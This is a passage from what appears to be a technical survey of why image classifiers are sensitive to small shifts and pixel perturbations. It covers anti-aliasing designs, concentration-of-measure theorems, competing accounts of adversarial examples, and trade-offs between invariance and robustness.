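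Two experiments support this explanation. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the features at different depths of the ImageNet networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels predicted from early layers, and the share grew with depth as the network subsampled more often. They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with no subsampling. It was perfectly invariant, even when photographs were shrunk to sizes it had never seen, and about as accurate (80%) as a similar network with subsampling. But avoiding subsampling is impractical for large images, because the network must compute every position in every layer.

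Subsampling can also make a network less sensitive to shifts. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, point out that a stride of 2 halves the distance a feature moves, which matters if the last layers weigh each position separately instead of averaging. They measured the similarity between the output scores for original and shifted CIFAR-10 images, where 1 means that the scores keep the same proportions. With pooling windows 2 pixels wide, subsampling by a factor of 8 left the similarity almost unchanged (0.63 without it and 0.61 with it). With windows 5 pixels wide, it raised the similarity from 0.62 to 0.79, though none of these networks was close to invariant. Wide windows make neighbouring values alike, so it matters less which of them the network keeps.

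### Invariance for familiar images only

A network could still learn to be invariant. Standard ImageNet training uses randomly placed crops, so a picture and a copy of it shifted by one pixel are equally likely to appear. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for images that resemble the training images. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. In the Tibetan terrier class, for example, almost every picture is a close-up of the dog's face. A network can therefore fit the training set without learning to classify a small terrier in a corner.

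As expected, a one-pixel change altered more labels when the photograph filled less of its frame. It altered about 10% of them when the photograph nearly filled the frame, and about 30% for the newer networks when the photograph was 100 pixels wide.

That comparison also changes how much of the frame is empty, so Azulay and Weiss ran a test with crops alone. They measured each image's similarity to its ten nearest training images, using ResNet50's last features. Almost no labels changed for the most typical images, but nearly 30% changed for the least typical. Unusual images are also harder to classify, and low-confidence predictions change more easily. Confidence did predict sensitivity, but apparently less well than similarity did, so it probably explains only part of the effect.

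In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, one network was trained on shrunken, shifted images and another on enlarged, cropped ones. Each became more stable mainly on the kind of image it was trained on.

### Blurred pooling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added the missing blur to standard networks. Engineers had long treated blurring and max pooling as alternatives, and they preferred max pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang noticed that max pooling with a stride of 2 takes the maximum around every position and then drops every second result, so the blur can go between these two steps.

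His example is the circular signal $(0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1)$. Ordinary max pooling over pairs gives $(0,1,0,1)$ for this signal and $(1,1,1,1)$ after a shift of one place. With the blur from the earlier example, the results are $(0.5,1,0.5,1)$ and $(0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75)$, which are closer together and have equal sums.

The usual measure of success is consistency, the share of images that get the same label at two positions. On CIFAR-10, with circular shifts and no shifted training images, a blur seven pixels wide raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and its accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. When the training set included shifted images, consistency still rose, from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.2%. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet50's consistency by up to 2.1 points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points of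 consistency. The gain in accuracy surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

With circular padding, an ordinary network is already exactly invariant to shifts by multiples of its total stride, and blurring adds no other shifts. The VGG network halves the resolution of its feature maps five times, so its total stride is 32. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the only circular shifts this covers are those that leave the image unchanged.

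Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks and found the improvement fairly small. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels for small photographs in a black frame, and up to 20% for unusual crops. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that blurred pooling is not exactly equivariant and proposes a pooling step that provably is. But even with a perfect filter before subsampling, a later ReLU can still treat the samples from the original and shifted images differently.

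### Choosing the grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a way to subsample without blurring. Keeping every second value of a signal can start from the first value or the second, and a one-place shift swaps the two results. Their method computes both and keeps the one with the larger norm. For $(0,1,0,0)$ the candidates are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and it keeps $(1,0)$. For the shifted signal they are $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and it keeps $(0,1)$. The two outputs contain the same values in different places, so they have the same sum and the same maximum, even after a ReLU. An image has four candidate grids instead of two.

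With circular padding and a final average over positions, this makes the network exactly invariant to every circular shift by a whole number of pixels, even before training. The only exceptions occur when two grids have equal norms. Such ties affected 2 and 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images in two networks that combined the method with blurring. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's consistency rose from 90.9% to 100% and its accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%.

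*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) describes a version that keeps the guarantee but learns which grid to choose, instead of always taking the one with the largest norm.

Chaman and Dokmanić also compared learned and built-in invariance by turning the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, an orientation none of the networks had seen in training. Consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on random shifts, and from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network with blurring. The network with adaptive grids stayed at 100%, although its accuracy on the upside-down images was only 45%. These results agree with Azulay and Weiss's claim that networks learn invariance mainly for familiar images.

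### Alias-free networks

When a camera moves, the scene rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, each pixel takes a value that previously lay between two pixels, so choosing among the old grids does not help because none of them contains the new values. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) built a network that is also exactly invariant to fractional circular shifts. To shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, they reconstruct the smooth signal that the pixels sample, move it and sample it again.

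They started from ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network, and removed every source of aliasing.

1. Before each subsampling step, the network uses a Fourier transform to delete all waves too fine for the new grid.
2. A quadratic function with learned coefficients replaces the usual activation function. Squaring a wave only doubles its frequency, since $\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2kt)$. ReLU instead puts a sharp corner in the wave, which contains arbitrarily high frequencies. The network can therefore double the resolution of its maps, apply the quadratic without any aliasing, delete the waves that are too fine for the original grid, and return to it.
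3. ConvNeXt rescales the features at each position separately, which is another nonlinear step. The new version rescales a whole layer by one number.

Filtering before the first subsampling step initially only blurred the photograph, and accuracy fell to 79.0%. Adding an activation function before that step raised accuracy to 81.5%. The finished network reached 81.0%, about one point below the original network.

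Vision transformers need more changes. Cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide subsamples it with a stride of 16, and position codes tie each patch to its place. Ordinary attention also applies a nonlinear function to comparisons between patches. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) started with XCiT, a transformer that compares feature channels instead. It multiplies two channels at each position and sums the products, so shifting both channels equally leaves the result unchanged. Michaeli and Soudry removed the position codes, replaced the patch-cutting step with several smaller, filtered ones, and filtered around each activation function. Quadratic activations lowered accuracy too much here, so they kept the standard function, which still causes slight aliasing. The model is therefore close to invariant, but not exactly invariant, to both whole-pixel and fractional shifts.

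The table gives results on ImageNet. The convolutional networks use circular padding, and every test uses circular shifts. The blur in the second row is five pixels wide.

| Network | Change | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts (%) | Consistency, half-pixel shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 64.9 | 80.4 | – |
| ResNet-18 | blurred pooling | 66.9 | 87.9 | – |
| ResNet-18 | adaptive grid | 67.1 | 100 | – |
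| ConvNeXt | none | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| ConvNeXt | adaptive grid | 82.1 | 99.998 | 93.2 |
| ConvNeXt | alias-free | 81.0 | 100 | 100 |
| XCiT-Small | none | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| XCiT-Small | adaptive grid | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 |
| XCiT-Small | alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Michaeli and colleagues also measured accuracy under the worst shift. When they tried every whole-pixel shift of 1 to 31 pixels in each direction, the ordinary ConvNeXt labelled only 76.6% of images correctly at every shift. The adaptive grid kept its full 82.1%, so it is the better choice if shifts are always whole pixels. With half-pixel steps, its accuracy fell to 79.7%, below the alias-free network's 81.0%. In another test, with shifts of at most one pixel, the adaptive grid did slightly worse than the ordinary network (76.3% against 77.8%).

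The alias-free ConvNeXt took 418 hours to train, compared with 84 for the original, and the alias-free transformer took 487 hours, compared with 69. The alias-free ConvNeXt also took more than six times as long to classify an image. Much of this time goes into changing the resolution around every activation function, and Michaeli and colleagues expect that better-optimized code would reduce it.

### Borders and real camera movement

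A circular shift takes the strip that leaves one edge of an image and puts it at the opposite edge, which creates a visible seam in a photograph of a street. When a camera turns, that strip disappears and new scenery enters. No network can be guaranteed to give the same label in that case, because the object may leave the frame. Circular shifts match real ones for an object on a plain background, such as a retina in a medical image, and for horizontal turns of a 360-degree camera.

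The guarantee for circular fractional shifts also assumes that all detail too fine for the pixel grid was removed before the scene was sampled. Camera lenses remove the finest detail, but the camera's software then alters the image nonlinearly.

The designs still help with more realistic shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić tested CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary zero padding on randomly placed crops. Adaptive grids raised a ResNet-18's consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, and adding a blur raised it to 96.3%, so the designs kept part of their improvement but no longer guaranteed consistency. Michaeli and colleagues shifted the crop window within larger ImageNet photographs. Under the worst shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction, the alias-free ConvNeXt was 2.9 points more accurate than the original and 2 points more accurate than the adaptive version. In a similar test with shifts of up to 6 pixels,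 the alias-free transformer outperformed an ordinary vision transformer, a Swin transformer and its own baseline.

Padding causes a separate problem that would remain even without subsampling. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use padding to work out where things are. Suppose a filter copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, and the values beyond the edges are zero. The signal $(0,0,0,1)$ gives $(0,0,1,0)$, but $(1,0,0,0)$ gives $(0,0,0,0)$ because its bright pixel would land outside the image. The maximum over all positions is therefore 1 if the pixel was at the right end and 0 if it was at the left. Kayhan and van Gemert found that a network with a single convolutional layer can learn to distinguish perfectly between a patch at the top left and one at the bottom right.

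In deep networks, this positional information spreads far from the border because each layer passes it further inwards. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a black margin 128 pixels wide around the picture. No pixel in a standard ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so such a network can detect position anywhere in the image.

Networks use position even when the task does not require it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to say whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images arranged the same way and 8.4% when the heights were swapped, so the network had mostly learned to use height. With circular padding, accuracy was 73.7% in both cases, because wrapping the image makes pixels on opposite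 edges neighbours. Padding with enough zeros for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel worked best, with 89.7% accuracy in both cases. In the example above, this padding adds an output position outside the image, where the lost bright pixel can appear.

On photographs, border handling and blurring contributed separately. With diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels on 200 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 had a consistency of 86.4%. The extra padding raised this to 88.4%, blurred pooling to 88.3%, and the two together to 90.0%. With only 50 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the padding also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with the full training set. One likely reason is that position is partly useful in photographs, where the sky is usually at the top and sofas are near the bottom. A network with enough examples can learn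 which of these patterns are reliable.

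## Whether a nearby boundary is unavoidable: theory since 2018

Engineers know how to remove subsampling, which is a flaw in a network's design, but the short distance from most images to the decision boundary might be unavoidable. In 2018, three groups proved that if images are spread out in certain ways, no classifier can keep its boundary far from most of them. Later measurements suggest that real images are not spread out like that, and the theorems also allow much greater distances than networks achieve. Much of the explanation must therefore lie in what networks learn, and there are at least four competing accounts of that.

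### Errors on a sphere

Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a typical coordinate has size about $1/\sqrt n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3{,}072$, so this is 0.018, and about 95% of the surface lies within 0.036 of the equator. More generally, if a region covers half the sphere, more than 98% of the sphere lies within 0.05 of that region. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

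Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) linked a classifier's error rate to its adversarial perturbations in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their two classes are points spread uniformly on two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Let $E$ be the part of the inner sphere that a classifier mislabels. Among all subsets of the sphere with a given area, a cap (the region around a pole) has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. The average distance to $E$ is therefore at most the average distance to a cap of the same area.

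For a 1% error rate, this limit is easy to estimate. Each coordinate is nearly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap starts at a height of $2.33/\sqrt n$. A typical point is near the equator and has to climb about that far:

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.99)}{\sqrt n} = \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.042.$$

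Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would raise the limit to only about 0.086. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude. The constant comes from the normal approximation, which Gilmer and colleagues checked by sampling.

They trained networks on these spheres in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. They also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. On this dataset, better training could have moved the errors much farther away only by making them rarer.

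The theorem assumes that the points are uniform on the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. One of the network designs, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that classifies points on the two spheres almost perfectly, even with a modest training set. The method links all points closer than roughly 1.42, which picks out the inner class because random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84.

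### Bounded densities and smooth generators

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the sphere with the cube of all images whose $n$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the density of class $c$ never exceeds some number $U_c$, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the cube. They also assume that the classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube's volume. The probability that a random image of class $c$ is either mislabelled or within distance $\varepsilon$ of another label is then at least

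$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, this exceeds 99.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$, although opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 images are 55 units apart. Unlike the sphere theorem, this one also applies to classifiers that make no errors.

The result depends heavily on $U_c$. Suppose each pixel value in a class varies uniformly and independently over half of its range. The class then fills $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U_c = 2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18.4. That is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice.

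Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about where images come from instead. They suppose that a generator $g$ turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, called latent variables, into an image. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest version, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the generated images, then

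$$P(\text{distance} \le \eta) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this probability is 83%. The norm of $z$ is typically about $\sqrt d$. If images have the same typical norm and $L = 1$, a perturbation of length $2L$ is 20% of the norm for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$. The generator could also produce the perturbed image, so the theorem does not rely on unnatural images.

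The last two theorems cover every classifier, including a person who has to pick one label for each image. Yet people seldom misread a photograph after a tiny change. If people are robust, the theorems' assumptions must be false for natural images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that natural images could not then come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables. With $d = 100$ there is no conflict, because the permitted perturbations are large. The theorem also limits only the length of a perturbation, and a short perturbation may still be easy to see. A changed label does not have to be a mistake in either theorem, because if classes were packed so tightly, a short step could turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog.

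### Limits and measured distances

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with distances measured on trained networks, using images from generators with 100 latent variables. The table gives both as a percentage of the image's norm, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At least a quarter of images must have a boundary within the limit, and the measured columns give the distance within which a quarter of generated images had one.

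| Dataset and network | Theoretical limit | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 36 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The theorem would allow the ordinary Wide ResNet's boundary to be 500 times farther away than it is. Adversarial training increased the distance tenfold, but the limit was still 50 times larger, so the theorem does not explain why the boundary is so close. Some of the gap comes from the estimate of the generator's smoothness. When Fawzi and colleagues instead measured perturbations of the latent variables, which does not require that estimate, the limit was only 2.4 to 6.4 times the observed value.

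### Measuring concentration on real images

A more direct test is to look for a set of errors that is far from most real images. If one exists, concentration does not force errors to be close. Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by cutting off the extreme 1% of digits along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with an average distance of 1.3 to an error for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%.

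Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For perturbations with a limited $\ell_\infty$ norm, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then counted how many test images were close enough to the error set for an allowed perturbation to produce an error. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, 29% of the images were within that distance of an error set containing 14% of them. An adversarially trained network with a 13% error rate failed on 53% under the same perturbations. On MNIST, the gap between the two results was much smaller, 8.3% against 10.7%, which suggested that the trained network was already close to the best possible.

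That suggestion did not last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat cut, as Gilmer and colleagues had done. The reason a flat cut works so well is visible in the formula for normally distributed data. If the data have standard deviation $\sigma$ along their most variable direction, the best error set holding a share $\alpha$ of them is within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a share

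$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 26% for $\sigma = 1$ but only 6.1% for $\sigma = 10$. Unlike points on a sphere, photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie at the far end of a direction with high variation. On MNIST, only 1.75% of the digits were now within reach of an error set holding about 1.2% of them, at the same perturbation size as before. On CIFAR-10, 6.3% of the images were within reach of a 5% error set, compared with 18.1% for the boxes.

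Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial examples on these datasets. This seems right for the theorems as stated, but their error sets are artificial, and nobody has shown that a network could learn to make errors only on one side of a hyperplane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the calculation must also account for the labels. A real classifier makes its mistakes where images are hard to label, and those images may lie among the others.

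Dimension may also matter less than the theorems suggest. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable Euclidean distance to the boundary grows in proportion to the image's width, so the enlarged task is no harder. Ordinary networks were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted proportion, which suggests that the training was responsible. Networks were also far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to nearly the same dimension (3,136 pixels), which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the photographs.

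Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a similar test on real photographs, shrinking the same pictures to several resolutions. They build on a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if, for at least one class, nearly all the images lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The photographs met this condition, so the assumption of a bounded density fails for them. But adversarial perturbations still became easier to find at higher resolutions, even on networks built or trained for robustness. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

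Some concentration results concern the network instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) deals with networks whose weights are random, so their adversarial examples cannot result from anything learned from data. Training could remove this weakness, but evidently does not remove all of it.

### Four accounts of the learned boundary

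Researchers have not agreed on what goes wrong in training. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity, non-robust features and off-manifold inputs as explanations. These can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the near-linearity of networks. In a linear score, many tiny changes add up if each has the same sign as its weight. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1, changing every input value by 0.01 in this way moves the score by 3.07. With random signs the changes mostly cancel, and the typical movement is 0.055. If near-linearity is the cause, less linear models should be more robust. There is good evidence that networks are nearly linear close to an image, including the small number of steps DeepFool needs.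 The prediction about robustness has less support, because adversarial training both flattens boundaries and moves them farther away. Linearity explains why a short search succeeds, but not why the gradient is so large compared with the winning class's lead in score.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason for the large gradient. Suppose that images have two coordinates, that $x_1$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that $x_2$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The classifier $F = x_1$ makes no errors, and its boundary is 1 unit from every image. The classifier $F = x_1 + 50x_2$ also makes no errors, since the second term is at most 0.5 in magnitude, but its boundary is only $1/\sqrt{2501}$, or about 0.02, from the point $(1, 0)$. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary,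 so the tilt does not affect accuracy.

If tilting is the cause, adversarial perturbations should consist mostly of patterns that vary little between images. The 2017 curvature measurements fit this, because adversarial perturbations had a large component in a small shared subspace in which images differ very little. Gilmer and colleagues also cut MNIST along a direction of low variance. The piece they cut off held 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 from the average digit, so a tilted boundary can be both accurate and very close. But tilting cannot be the only cause, because networks trained on their spheres, which vary equally in all directions, also had adversarial examples.

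Both accounts treat the sensitivity as a defect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns are real evidence about the class. People do not use these "non-robust features", but training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. If so, a network should be able to learn a task from adversarial perturbations alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to the next class in the list, then gave it that label. Every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

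This is strong evidence that some perturbations carry useful information, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network without fooling others, and a new network could not learn the task from them. So at least some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network's boundary.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the idea that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. In their model, the decision boundary moves close to this surface early in training and stays there, then forms shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface is therefore enough to cross the boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*,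 had already pointed out that there are many directions in which to step off a low-dimensional surface.

This account predicts that perturbations which stay on the image surface must be much longer than those that leave it. Shamir and colleagues found this in experiments, but any restriction to fewer directions lengthens the perturbation anyway. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for flat boundaries, restricting a CIFAR-10 perturbation to 100 random directions would lengthen it about 5.5 times. The generators in the earlier table have 100 latent variables, so their results can be roughly compared with this figure. On CIFAR-10, staying among generated images lengthened the perturbation 21 times for VGG and 30 times for the ordinary Wide ResNet, well beyond 5.5. Adversarial training increased the distance off the surface tenfold but the distance along it only 1.4 times, as deeper dents would. On SVHN,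 though, the perturbation lengthened only 2.8 and 2.2 times for the two ResNets, which gives the account little support.

Measurements made during training also do not clearly match this account. Dents that form slowly should move the boundary away from the training images, but Mickisch and colleagues saw the distance jump after the first pass through the data and then shrink. Their networks were small, and an average over all images could hide the boundary moving closer early in that first pass.

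Some adversarial examples lie on the surface. Gilmer and colleagues restricted their search to the spheres and still found errors close to most points. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a similar 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues as proof that leaving the surface cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Errors off the surface should be easier to remove. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, the distance to its boundary under arbitrary pixel changes is at least half the distance along the surface. The Wide ResNet's distance on CIFAR-10 would rise from 0.02% of the norm to about 0.3% if the generator covers real images well and the program can find the nearest generated image.

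## Trade-offs between invariance and robustness to pixel changes: work since 2019

Moving the decision boundary away from every image does not always improve a classifier, which can be too sensitive, changing its label when the object has not changed, or too invariant, keeping its label when the object has changed. A network that ignores every small change to a picture of a 3 will also ignore the few pixels that turn the 3 into a 5. This conflict affects every classifier. Robustness to pixel changes can also conflict with invariance to rotations and shifts, but this has been proved only for simplified data, and much of the conflict seen in experiments seems to come from current training methods.

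### Different objects, identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made pictures of different objects that get exactly the same class scores. They used an invertible network $F$, which turns an image into as many features as it has pixel values and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. The first features, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$. On ImageNet, there are 1,000 scores and roughly 150,000 unused features. The network's error was 29.5%, close to a ResNet-18's 30.4%.

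To make a picture, they took the scores of one image and the ignored features of another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The resulting image looked like the second image but had all the same class scores as the first. This worked for almost any pair of images from MNIST or ImageNet. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on a ResNet-152, so the invertible design is not the cause.

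Any classifier has to discard information, since a thousand scores cannot record 150,000 pixel values, and it should ignore things like the background. Surprisingly, the ignored features largely determined which object a person saw.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Let $I(y;z)$ be the mutual information, the number of bits that the features $z$ reveal about the label $y$. For an invertible network,

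$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s),$$

where the last term is what the ignored features add once the scores are known. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and an animal's head and its body each identify the class perfectly in the training images. The label contains one bit, and the head supplies all of it. The body then adds nothing, so the loss gives the network no reason to use it. If someone later replaces the body and leaves the head alone, the scores stay the same.

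Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored features, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes everything that predicts the label into the scores. They prove that the scores then stay fully informative when the images change, but the proof assumes that the training succeeds completely and restricts how the images may change.

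### When the protected range is too large

These pictures can be very far from the originals in pixel space. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for excessive invariance close to an image, within the range where a robust network should keep its label. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign the image $x$ to a different class. A classifier that keeps its label under every change up to a size $\varepsilon$ larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must mislabel the changed image at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. With a smaller $\varepsilon$ it avoids that error, but it may still mislabel harmless variations farther away.

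No single radius can include every harmless change to an image and exclude every harmful one if some harmless changes are longer than some harmful ones. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A better distance measure would have to place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could then label each image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

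They tested the argument on MNIST with an attack that never consults a classifier.

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate and shift those digits slightly, which does not change what they are, and pick the version closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Split the difference between the two images into patches of pixels, and apply only as many patches as it takes to turn the 8 into a 3.

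A simpler version changes every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each version produced 100 altered digits. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The patch method succeeded on 55 of its 100 digits and changed about 26 pixels in each. The other method succeeded on 21 at a limit of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. Hand editing at 0.4 had a success rate of 88%. At that limit, white ink can fade to 0.6 and black background can brighten to 0.4, so little contrast has to remain.

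The table shows how often networks agreed with people, counting only the altered digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces each pixel to black or white. Some entries are for networks tested outside the range they were designed for.

| Change to the digit | Undefended (%) | Binary-ABS (%) | Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.3 (%) | Adversarial training, Euclidean up to 2 (%) |
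|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| A few pixels | 80 | 47 | 56 | 27 |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All pixels, up to 0.4 | 51 | 8 | 16 | 19 |

The undefended network did best in every row of altered digits, but it was far from reliable. The 0.3 row is based on few images. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

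A mathematical guarantee that a network's label will survive small pixel changes does not help when those changes alter the true class. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People relabelled 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that missed every change of class would score about the same.

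### Why overly robust networks still score well

These networks are accurate on ordinary test digits even though they ignore real changes of class, because MNIST contains few images between the classes. Two purely black-and-white digits differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so no image is within 0.4 of both. A network can therefore give every image within 0.4 of a digit the same label as that digit without contradiction. No classifier can do this at 0.5, because every image can then be changed to the same uniform grey.

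Tramèr and colleagues also give a small model. A feature $x_1 = \pm 0.5$ determines the true class, and a second feature $x_2 = \pm 1$ agrees with it in, say, 95% of a curated dataset. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is 95% accurate even if every feature may change by 0.99. But changing $x_1$ by just over 0.5 can reverse its sign, and with it the true class, without changing the classifier's prediction. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature like $x_2$. It is a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well within the dataset and remains predictive after pixel changes of 0.4.

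Data augmentation can make such accidental features less useful. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the pixel attack during training, the networks agreed with people more often. In this case, geometric invariance reduced excessive invariance to pixel changes. However, networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

Photographs should have the same problem when the pixel changes are large enough. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32 brightness levels out of 255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture from one class towards another, though standard tests allow changes of only 8. On ImageNet, networks are probably not yet robust enough for the conflict to matter much. The models that Scionis and colleagues tested all misclassified most images when the changes had a Euclidean length of 3, which is far below the goldfinch's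 19 if both figures use the same pixel scale.

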